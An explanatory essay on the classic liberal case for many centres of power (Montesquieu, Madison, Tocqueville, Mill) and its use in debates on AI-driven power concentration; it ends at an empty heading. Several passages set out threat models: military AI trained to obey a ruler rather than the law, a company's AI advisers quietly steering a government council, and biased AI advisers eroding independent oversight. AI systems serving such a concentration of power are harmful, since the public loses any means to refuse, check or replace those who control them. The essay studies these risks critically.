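# Many centres of power and outside experts as guards against state domination, and the argument's use in debates on AI

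## The claim that freedom needs many centres of power

The idea that people stay free only where power has many centres has run through liberal political thought since the eighteenth century. A centre of power here means a person or body that can act, and refuse, without the central government's permission, such as an independent court, a provincial parliament, a church, a newspaper or a large firm. Without them, those who control the state can do as they please with people who have no effective way to refuse or resist. This is state domination, and it depends more on the ruler's position than on his conduct, since a mild ruler whom nobody can refuse still dominates his subjects.

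Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), gave the idea its best-known constitutional form, and James Madison used it forty years later to defend the proposed Constitution of the United States. Alexis de Tocqueville, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek extended it to local government, the civil service and economic planning. These older authors could assume that governing a country takes a great many people. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt, so writers on AI have taken up the idea again.

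In premises and conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. People who hold power tend to extend it.
2. A written limit on power does not enforce itself, so somebody has to enforce it.
3. Nobody can enforce a limit against a ruler without some power that the ruler cannot withdraw at will.
4. Therefore people are safe from domination only where others besides the ruler can refuse his orders, expose what he does and replace him.

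This argument establishes the need for one rival to the ruler. The case for many rivals rests on the practical judgement that a ruler can bribe, frighten or defeat a single rival, and that a rival who wins may become the next ruler. The conclusion is also only that many centres of power are necessary for freedom, not that they are sufficient. Eighteenth-century Poland had plenty of independent nobles, but Montesquieu ranked it as the worst kind of aristocracy because its peasants were slaves to those nobles.

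### Montesquieu on divided power

Montesquieu argues from what he calls constant experience that anyone with power is apt to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. He adds that even virtue needs limits, so choosing better rulers does not solve the problem. His remedy is to arrange offices so that "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu's chapter on England divides the work of government into making laws, carrying out public business, and judging crimes and disputes. If the same people make the laws and carry them out, they may pass tyrannical laws to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary control over life and liberty, and a judge who also commands the executive's force can behave as an oppressor. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, traces a good part of the chapter to John Locke and to English writers of Montesquieu's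 day.

Venice had separate bodies to make laws, execute them and judge, but Montesquieu gave the arrangement little credit because the members of all three came from the same nobility and so formed almost a single power. On his account, separating offices does little unless the people in them have separate interests, and a chart of the offices does not show whether they do.

Each holder of power also needs a way of stopping the others. Montesquieu distinguishes the power of resolving, which is the right to make a rule or amend someone else's, from the power of rejecting, which is only the right to annul one. Each house of the legislature may reject the other's measures, and the king may reject measures from either, but if he could also resolve, he would hold legislative as well as executive power. The legislature may not halt the executive, but it may examine how ministers have carried out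 the laws and may punish those ministers.

He seems to have been wrong to predict that liberty would end if executive power went to a group chosen from the legislature. Modern parliamentary governments, including Britain's, work in much that way, and many of those countries have stayed free for generations. Either he divided power between the branches in the wrong way, or something besides that division was protecting people.

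An earlier part of the same work suggests what that something might be. Montesquieu argues there that in monarchies where the prince is the source of all power, intermediate bodies keep him from ruling by whim. These are organisations that stand between the individual and the central government. His examples were the nobility, the clergy and the towns, with their own privileges and jurisdictions. He warned that a monarchy that abolished them would become either a popular state or a despotism. He also wanted judges, separate from the prince's council, to keep and revive the fundamental laws, because the council knows only what the prince wants at the moment. None of these bodies has to be strong, and he compared them to the weeds and pebbles that stop the sea at the shore. They don't have to be admirable either. He thought the power of the clergy dangerous in a republic but valued it in Spain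 and Portugal, where he saw no other barrier to arbitrary rule.

England is an awkward case for the two halves of Montesquieu's theory, the divided state and the intermediate bodies. He wrote that the English had abolished their intermediate bodies to favour their liberty, and would be one of the most servile nations on earth if they ever lost that liberty. A divided state can apparently keep people free by itself, but they have nothing to fall back on if the division fails.

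### Madison and the ambition of officeholders

Madison wrote his essays to persuade New Yorkers to accept the new federal Constitution. Opponents complained that the draft mixed branches that Montesquieu had wanted apart. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison accepted the principle of separation but argued that they had misread Montesquieu. He called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if those hands were many and elected. But the British constitution, Montesquieu's model, let the king veto bills and the Lords try impeachments. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could only have meant that nobody who holds the whole power of one branch may hold the whole power of another. He also found no American state constitution that kept the branches wholly apart.

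On this view, some mixing of powers makes the separation last, because each branch needs a hold on the others. Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough on their own. Virginia's constitution forbade any branch to exercise another's powers. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the legislature had gathered all of them anyway, because judges and executive officers depended on it for their livelihood and, in some cases, their posts. "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", he wrote of its members. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the state's conduct in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, had violated the right to jury trial, and had altered judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Two states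 are a small sample, Madison chose them as an advocate, and war partly excused their conduct. But they clearly show how a legislature can take over the other branches' powers, and that Madison's first fear was of an elected assembly rather than a president.

Madison's remedy, in *The Federalist 51*, relies on the officeholder's own ambition. As Publius Academy's *What Is Federalist 51 About* summarises it, each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. Each branch also needs legal means of defence, such as a veto. A senator who wants influence will then defend the Senate's powers, because his influence depends on them. Madison added what he called a "double security", in which the Constitution divides power first between the national government and the states, and then among the branches within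 each. The Bill of Rights Institute's *The Purpose of Government* treats the two levels of government as a step beyond the older doctrine of separated branches. Madison also hoped for a safeguard that lay in society and that the framers did not have to design, since a large country would contain so many interests and religious sects that no majority could easily combine to oppress the rest.

The link between ambition and office has drawn the most criticism. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes attacked it in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, which, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, challenged the conventional understanding of checks and balances. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes the pattern they had in mind, in which members of Congress resist a president from the other party, so that the parties do the checking. If so, the check should weaken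 whenever one party holds both branches. Jacobin's *How the Constitution's Framers Got It Wrong* (2025) argues that ambition now leads members of Congress to bargain away their own power to President Trump. This opinion piece about one Congress cannot settle the general question, but Madison's own reasoning allows for the result. A legislator whose career depends on his party's leader, and hardly at all on his chamber's standing, has every reason to surrender the chamber's powers.

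In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that blocks what he and most of the country want.

### Four protections

The document alone cannot be the reason the president obeys it. The classic writers offer at least four protections, which are easy to confuse, partly because one group of people can provide several. The nobles in Montesquieu's theory, for example, sit as a house of the legislature and also have privileges of their own to defend outside it.

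Division within the state means separate branches and levels of government. It prevents those who make a rule from also applying it and judging complaints about it. A constitution can establish this division, at least formally, but the formal division did little for Venice or Virginia.

Organisations outside the state prevent the government from dealing with people one at a time. A government can easily punish one person who refuses an order, but a union, a church or an opposition party can bring thousands to refuse together, which is why Tocqueville valued associations so highly. A constitution can forbid the government to ban such organisations, but it cannot make anyone join them or run them well. If Levinson and Pildes are right, even the division of power within the state depends on them, since the parties that give Congress its will to resist are organisations outside the state.

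On this view, freedom also depends on independent knowledge, held by people outside the government who know enough to tell whether its claims are true and its policies work. Without them, rulers are the only judges of their own performance. Montesquieu wanted the legislature to examine how ministers carried out the laws, but a legislature with no information of its own can examine only what ministers choose to show it. Mill worried about a bureaucracy that employed all the able people and left no competent critics outside. Hayek held that much useful knowledge is spread among many people and that no one has all of it. Law can protect free speech and require the government to publish its records, but it cannot produce expertise where there is none.

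The last protection is the ruler's need for willing helpers. People have to collect taxes, make arrests and keep accounts, and any of them can refuse, delay or do the job badly. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe two layers of this dependence. Heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could turn on them. They have also needed the wider population, whose labour, spending and military service gave it a stake in how the country was run. This dependence exists because ruling takes a lot of work that only people have been able to do, not because a constitution created it, so a new technology could remove it without any change in the law.

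### Extreme power concentration

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including when others resist, which they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber.

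The two accounts set different conditions. Hadshar points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so seizing even a very powerful government would be only a step towards that level of control. Stead and Hobbs emphasise permanence, so a dictatorship that a revolt could still bring down would not meet their condition. Both conditions are narrower than state domination, which Virginia's 173 legislators could have imposed without being a tiny group or ruling for ever.

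The small group could be in government, in a company, or in an alliance of the two. A head of government might dominate through the state if he had military AI systems trained to obey him rather than the law. A company could dominate without holding any office. Stead and Hobbs describe a firm that can dictate terms to governments and industries because they cannot do without its AI infrastructure. Hadshar illustrates an alliance with an invented story in which the US government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. One company obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within a few years, that company's systems are steering every major decision, while the president remains in office.

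An alliance between a government and a very large company is the hardest case for the classic argument, because each is the obvious check on the other. A rough precedent appears in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay by Paul Tucker. Tucker, a former Bank of England official, recalls that big businesses allied with the Nazi party in the 1930s, and that a school of post-war German liberals concluded from this that competition law should prevent private political power as well as protect economic efficiency. But strengthening one side against the other is also risky. Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

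A tiny group with secure power might be generous. Hadshar grants that AI might make everyone rich, and that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to silence or torture anybody. Montesquieu would not have called this liberty. He defined political liberty as the tranquillity of mind that comes from confidence in one's own safety, and he thought it required a government under which nobody need fear anybody else. People whose comfort depends on a ruler's goodwill do not have that confidence. Someone who cares only about welfare may not be persuaded, but that disagreement is about what freedom is worth rather than about AI.

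Advances in AI have revived the question of whether freedom needs many centres of power. AI systems now write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found them nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Stead and Hobbs report that three firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

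Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs such an undertaking has to persuade its workers that it is at least acceptable, but would not need to persuade an AI workforce. Tucker argues that this kind of change may end a trend of about three centuries in which new technology generally increased people's ability to resist their rulers. Factories, for example, brought together workers who could press jointly for rights and then for the vote. He fears that surveillance is reversing the trend, and cites research on China by David Yang and co-authors, who found that state surveillance reduces protest and that protest in turn leads the state to invest in more advanced technology.

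None of this is certain to go further. Hadshar accepts that AI capabilities may level off, that competition may keep strong systems in many hands, and that voters, courts and the press may successfully defend their positions if they can see what is happening. Their ability to see this depends heavily on independent knowledge, which biased AI advisers could also weaken.

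## Tocqueville on central administration, local government and associations

Montesquieu relied on nobles, clergy and privileged towns to stand between a ruler and his subjects. The French Revolution abolished most of these bodies, and Alexis de Tocqueville, a magistrate from a noble family, did not believe that anyone could restore them. In 1831 he began a tour of the United States, which had never had a European-style aristocracy. In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), he argued that the citizens of a country without one could build independent bodies for themselves through local government and voluntary associations.

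### Two kinds of centralisation

Tocqueville thought people used the word "centralisation" too loosely, and he distinguished two kinds. Governmental centralisation means that one authority makes the general laws and conducts foreign relations. Administrative centralisation means that the centre also directs local business, such as a town's roads and schools. A country can have the first without the second. In his account, England had a very strong central government but left administration to local people. Louis XIV made and interpreted the law for all of France, yet his administration was much less centralised than the one Tocqueville knew in the 1830s.

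Tocqueville could not conceive of a secure or prosperous nation without a strong central government, and he blamed the weakness of the German empire on member states that could refuse to cooperate even in matters that concerned them all. But he feared combining central government with centralised administration, because a government that both makes the laws and runs local affairs gets people used to setting their own will aside, every day and in everything.

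Tocqueville's model of local administration was the New England township, which had two or three thousand inhabitants and nineteen principal officers. The most important officers were the selectmen, elected every year. They handled ordinary business on their own responsibility but had to call the voters together for anything new. If the town needed a school, the selectmen explained why and gave the likely cost, and the meeting chose the site, voted the money and left them to carry out the decision. Ten citizens could demand a meeting to consider a project of their own. Anyone who refused an office paid a fine, but most offices carried some pay, so poorer citizens could afford to serve.

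The township still had to obey the state in matters that concerned everyone. It could not refuse a state tax, a state road across its land or an order to keep a school. But its own collector gathered the tax, and it built, paid for and supervised the school. The nearest French equivalent, the commune, worked under a prefect. The government in Paris appointed him to run the surrounding department, and a state collector gathered even the commune's local taxes. An American state had no such chain of command. If town officers neglected their duties, the state had to take them to court, where they could argue their case before a judge who was not their superior.

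This system had drawbacks, and Tocqueville thought the Americans had taken it too far. Towns neglected public order and abandoned useful projects halfway. Still, he argued that no central power, however skilful, could grasp all the details of a great nation's life, and that alert citizens would usually do more for themselves than officials could. He said he would prefer local administration even if the centre did the work better, because a people that leaves everything to one authority has nothing to fall back on when that authority fails or turns on them. More capable administrators, whether people or machines, would not have answered his main objection.

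### From equality to dependence

Tocqueville expected equality to lead democratic countries towards central administration without anyone forcing them. By equality he meant the end of inherited ranks rather than equal incomes. In an aristocracy everyone had ties to people above and below him, and nobody could attack a man without bringing others to his defence. Equality loosens those ties, so people withdraw into a circle of family and friends, a habit he called individualism, and leave public business to others.

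Such people are independent but weak. Tocqueville argued that they cannot expect much help from their equals, who owe them nothing and are just as weak, so they turn to the state, the one power above everybody. They also do so out of envy. A man who hates to obey his neighbour is willing to give the state a power because he feels that he is taking it from his neighbours. Governments welcome this, since uniform rules for similar people save them from inquiring into many details.

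The state then takes over work that people used to do together. Tocqueville listed poor relief, schools, savings banks and the building of roads and canals among the tasks European governments were taking over in his day. Each task the state takes on removes an occasion for neighbours to act together. They lose practice, so they are less able to do the next task themselves and readier to ask the state to do it.

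Tocqueville warned of a guardian power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", and he thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it. It would look after its citizens' security and pleasures, manage their main concerns, and cover society with small, uniform rules until they lost the habit of deciding anything for themselves. He thought elections would not prevent this, because people would leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master. He considered an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable one, but doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs would go on choosing well.

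Earlier rulers had not achieved this kind of control. The Roman emperors could kill or rob whomever they liked, but most provinces administered themselves, and daily life was largely outside the emperors' control. Tocqueville thought that any ruler who had tried to direct every subject personally would soon have failed, because he lacked the information and adequate administrative machinery, and because his subjects differed so much in rank. By 1840 Tocqueville saw all of these obstacles weakening.

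His later research complicates the first step in this argument. In 1835 he had called central administration one of the great innovations of the Revolution. By the time of *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) he had changed his mind, and he argued in one chapter that administrative centralisation in France predated the Revolution of 1789. In another, *The Administrative Habits of France Before the Revolution*, he remarked on how closely the intendants, the king's agents in the provinces, resembled the administrators who came after them. The monarchy had therefore centralised France while inherited ranks still existed, so equality cannot have been the only cause. Kings had weakened the nobles and the towns, and so helped to produce the isolated population that later looked to the state for everything. This makes the argument more worrying, because a ruler can start the process deliberately.

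### How citizens were to resist

Tocqueville looked for democratic substitutes for the old nobility. Nobles had carried out many public duties, and because they held their rank by birth, the king could not grant it or take it away at will. Tocqueville proposed to give some of these duties to local bodies of private citizens and to fill more offices by election. Voters choose an elected officer, so the government cannot easily dismiss him for refusing an order.

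Tocqueville wanted associations to replace the wealthy individuals whom a government could not crush quietly. A commercial company or a scientific society has money, members and a public voice. When it defends its own rights against the government, it also protects other people who might be next, even if it has no concern for liberty in general.

Tocqueville looked to the press and the courts to protect people whom no association would defend. A newspaper lets an isolated person appeal to the whole country, so he thought a free press much more valuable in a democracy than in an aristocracy. Courts must hear even the humblest person who brings a complaint, and they deal with the small matters in which he expected people to feel the new despotism. He also defended legal formalities, which democratic peoples find tiresome, because they slow down the strong and give the weak time to assess their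 situation.

Local office and associations also trained citizens. Town meetings, he wrote, are to liberty what primary schools are to science. People who have argued about where to build a school know how to hold a meeting, raise money and accept losing a vote, and they can use these skills when something larger is at stake. They also need them to resist a government, since an association whose members have never organised anything will not hold out for long.

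A government could turn the protection that associations give into a means of control. Tocqueville noted that in every European nation some kinds of association could form only after the state had examined their by-laws and given permission. In several countries there were attempts to extend this rule to all associations. If they succeeded, he expected the state to claim a right to supervise associations, and then to manage them. He added that people often resent the associations they depend on, because a strong private body looks like a privilege, and that a government can count on this resentment when it acts against an association.

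Local power can also oppress. Tocqueville admitted that French nobles had sometimes used the old provincial institutions to oppress people, and in the American South local self-government coexisted with slavery. A town that can refuse the central government's orders protects its inhabitants from that government, but they may still need a court, a newspaper or the central government itself to protect them from the town.

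### Disputes over the township and over reform

Scholars disagree about how well Tocqueville understood the township and how much he wanted to copy it. Goldhammer and Welch (2021) take up these questions in separate essays in *Tocqueville for Troubled Times*. Arthur Goldhammer, who has translated Tocqueville's main works, points out that Tocqueville never attended a town meeting. Tocqueville took much of his account from *The Town Officer*, a handbook that the historian Jared Sparks gave him at Harvard. Goldhammer suggests reading the township as an ideal type, and cites Jane Mansbridge's research as evidence of how far real town government departs from it.

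Goldhammer also argues that Tocqueville valued local participation mainly because it taught people how hard governing is, so that they would defer to abler men on national questions. If so, participation partly weakens resistance to tyranny, because people who have learned to defer are less likely to refuse. The text supports both readings. Tocqueville asks in one sentence how people without freedom in small matters could use it temperately in great ones, and in the next what resistance they could offer to tyranny if nothing united them.

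After the revolution of 1848, Tocqueville had to sit in parliament with radical deputies who, he suspected, had read only newspapers. Goldhammer takes this as a sign of a wider problem, that an association strong enough to resist the government may also be strong enough to take it over. Tocqueville gave no rule for telling in advance which associations would do so. Goldhammer adds that the United States sent copies of *Democracy in America* to Eastern Europe after 1989, but that local civic groups there were too weak to resist oligarchs and xenophobic populists.

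Cheryl Welch, in the other essay, challenges the picture of Tocqueville as an opponent of the central state. She quotes a note in the manuscript of the 1840 volume where he calls a strong and intelligent central power a first necessity in ages of equality. She also draws on *The Old Regime*, where he praised the province of Languedoc for public works that no single locality could have afforded. Regional representatives there worked with the royal administration. Languedoc is an exception to the third step of his own chain, because people kept acting together even though the centre took on a large task.

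His reform proposals for France, as Welch describes them, had little to do with townships. In the 1840s the government was giving deputies public posts in return for their votes, and the deputies were using posts to win over voters. Tocqueville wanted laws to restrict this practice, competitive examinations for the civil service, and a new opposition party that would widen the electorate slightly and shift some taxes from the poor to the rich. Little came of these proposals. He spoke badly without notes, and was so short-sighted that he offended colleagues by failing to recognise them. In 1851 Louis-Napoléon seized power in a coup. Two years later Tocqueville told the economist Nassau Senior that corruption was a worse fault of the new regime than its centralisation.

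Welch shows convincingly that Tocqueville was not an enemy of the state, and in the published book he writes that a democratic government ought to be active and powerful. But he could still have worried about guardianship. Examinations would have kept out incompetent and corrupt officials, but honest and able ones might make more complete guardians. Both concerns arise where citizens depend on an official's favour, because an official who can grant or refuse whatever people need can also make them afraid to oppose him, whether or not he takes bribes.

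### A guardian without a state

Several recent essays on AI start from this idea of a mild guardian. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, has published most of those that draw directly on Tocqueville. Its lecture *Greatness and the Machine* imagines a journalist called Elena who starts using an AI assistant to summarise documents and, without anyone forcing her, comes to use it for almost everything. Her stories come faster and her editor is delighted, but she no longer finds her own angle, and her rivals get the same view of the subject from the same assistant. The lecture argues that AI joins two dangers Tocqueville had kept apart, the state's power over what people do and public opinion's power over what they think.

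The lecture concludes that questions about who owns the models fall under Montesquieu's ideas about dividing power, and that soft despotism does not gather in one place, so there is nothing to divide. This is far from Tocqueville's view. His guardian was a single central government, and he thought its concentration of power was part of the danger. Elena and her rivals have also come to depend on one product, whose owner could change its advice to all of them at once. The owner may have no wish to dominate anybody, but Tocqueville thought his guardian was dangerous even though it had no such wish.

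The lecture also differs from Tocqueville in its remedy, which is for people to build tools that leave users more capable. It says that Tocqueville's work contains no policy programme, but his 1840 volume proposes elected local bodies, independent courts and a free press, and he proposed much more as a deputy. A tool that makes its user do some of the thinking could well preserve the habits he cared about, much as the township did. But one commenter on the lecture asked whether AI companies would build tools that demand this effort when they sell their products on convenience. Unless some outside body can require it, users have to rely on the company's goodwill.

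The Cosmos Institute also awarded prizes to two essays on the same theme. In one, the AI researcher Chris Pang argues that guardianship has always been limited by how closely it fits each person and how cheaply it reaches everyone. A standard lesson reaches millions of pupils but fits them badly, and a private tutor who adapts to each pupil can teach only a few. An AI tutor might adapt to each pupil and still reach millions. Tocqueville assumed that a central power would have to treat people uniformly. A guardian that treated each person differently would be harder to notice and oppose, because fewer people would share the same grievance.

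The other winner, who writes as A.E. Snow, argues that even a guardian state needed its citizens to work, vote, administer and fight, and that AI could make them superfluous. Snow hopes that voluntary institutions would then flourish, because a chess club needs human players however well machines play. This may be right about where people could still develop their abilities, but it gives less reason to think these institutions could check state power. A chess club could put little pressure on a government by refusing to play, whereas Tocqueville's associations could resist because they had wealth and influence.

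### Chalmers's proposal for AI

Alex Chalmers makes more practical use of Tocqueville in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He wants many institutions to set terms for the use of AI, but he rejects the best-known plans for spreading power over AI. Groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute want to move authority to the communities that AI affects, and some activists want those communities to own small, specialised models. Chalmers traces these ideas to anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin, and to Murray Bookchin, an American theorist who wanted local assemblies to hold final authority.

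His objections are mostly practical. Nobody has said who makes up the community for a model with users everywhere. Those who attend consultations tend to be activists, academics and professionals, who can capture the process. Small models still need computers, shared standards and someone to settle disputes, so they would bring back a central authority under another name. Communities that gave up large models would also lose some of their benefits, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. The first two objections apply to his own plan too, since professional bodies must decide who belongs and can be captured by their most active members.

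Chalmers takes from Tocqueville the idea that associations protect people because each has authority over only part of life, so a person in trouble with one can appeal to another. He draws his account of how such bodies last from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Many economists expected the users of such resources to ruin them, since each user gains from taking more and shares the damage with everyone else. Ostrom found communities that had avoided this, some for centuries, without privatising the resource or handing it to the state, as well as many that had failed.

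Chalmers picks out several features of the shared-resource systems that lasted. The people who used the resource made the rules, so they suffered if the rules were bad. They also learned what they needed to know to run the system by using it. For example, a farmer waiting for his turn at the canal could see whether his neighbour was taking too much. The systems had several overlapping ways of watching and punishing users, so one could fail without the whole system collapsing.

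Ostrom also described "nested enterprises", in which local bodies are part of larger ones. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a water court at least five centuries old settles disputes between communities. This is polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities each have a limited jurisdiction and none is supreme in every matter. It keeps a role for the centre, as does John Stuart Mill's rule that a state should spread power widely but centralise information.

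For AI, Chalmers would have governments, acting together where necessary, handle the security of the most capable models and set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Bodies in each field, such as medical associations, universities, insurers and open-source communities, would decide most other questions. Oncologists would decide how to use AI in cancer care, because they learn what works by using it. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that relied on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge doctors more for ignoring professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer could reject systems that fell short of a professional standard.

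### A medical board and a diagnostic system

Suppose a medical board lets radiologists use an AI system that looks for tumours in breast scans, but only if the hospital first tries it on its own patients, a doctor reviews every result, and the hospital reports missed cancers. This matches Ostrom's second feature well. Biopsies and later scans would show which tumours the system had missed, so ordinary medical work would test the system in a way a regulator in the capital could not easily repeat. But one hospital might see too few errors to find a pattern, so the board would have to pool reports from many hospitals. It would also need to know whenever the developer changed the model.

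The first feature fits less well. A farmer who makes bad rules for a canal loses his own crop, but when a board approves a bad system, the patients suffer most. Doctors risk a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, which is serious but not the same as suffering the harm themselves. Giving patients seats on the board would bring the arrangement closer to the ones Ostrom studied.

The checks in Chalmers's examples are only weak backups for one another. The insurer relies on professional norms, and the purchasing officer relies on a standard set by a professional body. If that body makes a mistake, or a developer wins it over, all three checks can fail together. To provide more independent protection, the insurer would have to study its own claims and the hospital would have to run its own trials.

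One reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute site argued that Ostrom's users wanted to preserve the resource they lived on, whereas taxi drivers who call a technology unsafe may only want to keep their jobs. Radiologists have a similar interest in a rule that a radiologist must review every scan. The rule may still be right, but the board should have to publish its evidence, including how many cancers radiologists miss without the system, and developers and patients should be able to challenge the rule in court.

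Choosing existing professions creates another bias. Chalmers mentions content moderators in Kenya, who know things about the strain of their work that a researcher in an American university cannot. He values the same kind of practical knowledge in oncologists, but the moderators have no licensing board. They would have little say under his plan unless they formed a union or another body of their own, as Tocqueville would probably have advised.

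Another reader argued that institutions push back only if the people inside them can survive refusing, and that otherwise a board or an insurer will pass on what more powerful people want. In the United States, state law creates the medical licensing boards, and governors usually appoint their members. Such a board can stand up to Washington more easily than to its own state government, so it is only partly an independent centre of power. Tocqueville's warning about associations that need the state's approval applies directly to it. A voluntary medical society is freer to object but cannot take away a licence.

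These bodies also act only after someone has built the models. The reader who raised this pointed out that computing power, model weights and cloud access are all upstream of a medical board. Chalmers concedes that no number of nested bodies can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies, but argues that those companies would have to satisfy many independent bodies instead of capturing one regulator.

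Chalmers's reply works where a company depends on customers whom these bodies can keep from it. A firm that sells mostly diagnostic software would have to take a medical board seriously, but a developer that earns most of its money from programmers could drop its hospital product and lose little. No medical board has power over systems that a developer uses only internally or supplies to an army. Chalmers also departs from Tocqueville, who meant associations chiefly to restrain the state. He uses them chiefly to restrain companies and leaves questions about the most dangerous systems to the government.

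## Mill on a bureaucracy that employs all the able

Tocqueville feared that citizens who stopped acting together would forget how to do it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who reviewed both parts of *Democracy in America*, shared this fear and added another, that a government might come to employ nearly everyone capable of judging it. He explained the second fear in the last pages of *On Liberty* (1859). The main principle of that book is that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill admitted that the last pages strictly concern a different subject, governments that want to help people rather than restrain them, for example by running a bank or a school.

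### Three objections to government help

Mill's first objection is that people with a personal interest in a business usually run it better than officials would. He said little about this because economists had already covered it.

Mill also argued, much as Tocqueville had, that people should often do a job themselves even when officials would do it better, because taking part in juries, town government and voluntary associations educates them. He added that people acting privately try many methods, while governments tend to do things the same way everywhere.

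Mill thought the most cogent objection was that each unnecessary task adds to the government's power. It gives more people something to hope for or fear from the government, and turns ambitious people into hangers-on of the government or of a party that wants to become it.

Better officials would resolve the complaint that government is inefficient, but they would do nothing to educate citizens. Mill argued that they would also make the growth of government power more dangerous.

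### Why better recruitment makes the danger greater

Mill imagined a country in which the roads, railways, banks, insurance offices, large companies, universities and public charities were all branches of the government, and town councils and local boards were departments of the central administration. Everyone who worked in these bodies depended on the government for appointment, pay and promotion. Mill thought such a country would be free only in name, even if it had a free press and an elected legislature. A bank manager could legally attack the government in a newspaper, but the government would decide on his next post.

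This dependence would exist even if the officials were incompetent, but Mill argued that the danger would grow as the government got better at finding able people. The Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854 had proposed choosing British civil servants by competitive examination. Opponents objected that the most talented people would not apply, because the professions and private companies offered better careers. Mill replied that the plan's failure to attract them would be its safety valve. If the government ran everything that needed organisation or broad judgement, and its examinations attracted the ablest people, nearly all the practical ability in the country would be inside one organisation. Everyone else would look to it for instructions, and talented people would seek their careers there.

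Both conditions are necessary. If a corrupt service gives its posts to ministers' relatives, many capable people remain outside it, with good reason to complain. If an excellent service has few tasks, people outside it can still run railways and hospitals. Mill made an exception for purely speculative ability, so his imaginary country might still have independent philosophers. But nobody outside the government would have the experience of managing a bank or a hospital needed to judge whether an official was right to call a reform impossible. Mill worried more about a shortage of experience than a shortage of intelligence, and more schooling would not have supplied that experience.

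In an 1854 paper, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII*, Mill welcomed the examinations as one of the great public improvements. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he called it absolutely necessary that they be competitive. He wanted to limit what the government did, but he still wanted it to choose its staff well.

### The tacit veto

In Mill's imaginary country, people outside the government had never done work like the officials', so they could not check them. Even a new monarch or minister could not make a reform that would harm the officials, because only they knew how to carry it out, and they could let it fail. Mill's example was Russia. The tsar could send any one official to Siberia, but he could not govern without the officials as a body, or against their will. Mill wrote that they had "a tacit veto" on his decrees, because they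 could fail to carry them out.

No single official can veto the tsar's orders. If a clerk openly refuses one, the tsar sends him to Siberia and replaces him. The veto works when many officials each delay a little, because the tsar then cannot tell whom to punish, or cannot punish them all without losing his government.

Mill thought a revolution would not change much. People who expect the state to do everything also blame it for everything, and in countries more rebellious than Russia they eventually overthrow the government. The new ruler then gives orders to the same officials, because nobody else can do their work.

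Mill thought the officials would not be free either, and that the more perfect their organisation became, the more completely it would bind them. He compared them to Chinese mandarins, who he said were as much tools of despotism as the humblest farmers, and to Jesuits, who he said were slaves to their order even though it existed for its members' collective power. An official who disliked how his department worked could not take his skills elsewhere, since every other employer would be part of the same government.

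Mill contrasted Russia with France and America. So many Frenchmen had served in the army, many as non-commissioned officers or higher, that every uprising included people who could take the lead and improvise a plan. Americans had the same ability in every kind of civil business. Any group of them left without a government could set up another and carry on public affairs in reasonable order. Mill concluded that nobody could enslave such a people by seizing the central administration. He overstated this when he called them certain to be free, because America still had slavery when he wrote. Its citizens' skill in self-government had protected only those allowed to take part.

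Mill returned in "Centralisation" (1862, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIX*) to the French, who could overthrow a government but could not do without the administration it left behind. He reported that French writers had learned from Louis-Napoléon's coup to connect despotism with everyday dependence on officials. They argued that if a government may interfere in everything, a command to a few soldiers can turn it into an open despotism at any moment. Mill was also appalled by a rule that nobody could sue or prosecute an official for an illegal act without the consent of the Council of State, whose members the government chose. Someone bullied by a petty official could complain only to the official's employer. Mill thought that the habit of trembling before anyone in uniform did more than almost anything else to make a people incapable of liberty.

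Mill's Russian and French examples are consistent because he claimed only that officials block what harms their own interests. Russian officials could block a tsar's decrees that threatened them, but a usurper who leaves officials in their posts and does not disturb their routines gives them little reason to resist. The tacit veto therefore protects the public only when the public and the officials happen to want the same thing. The French rule made the veto still less useful, because an official who carried out an illegal order had little to fear from a court.

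### Pedantocracy

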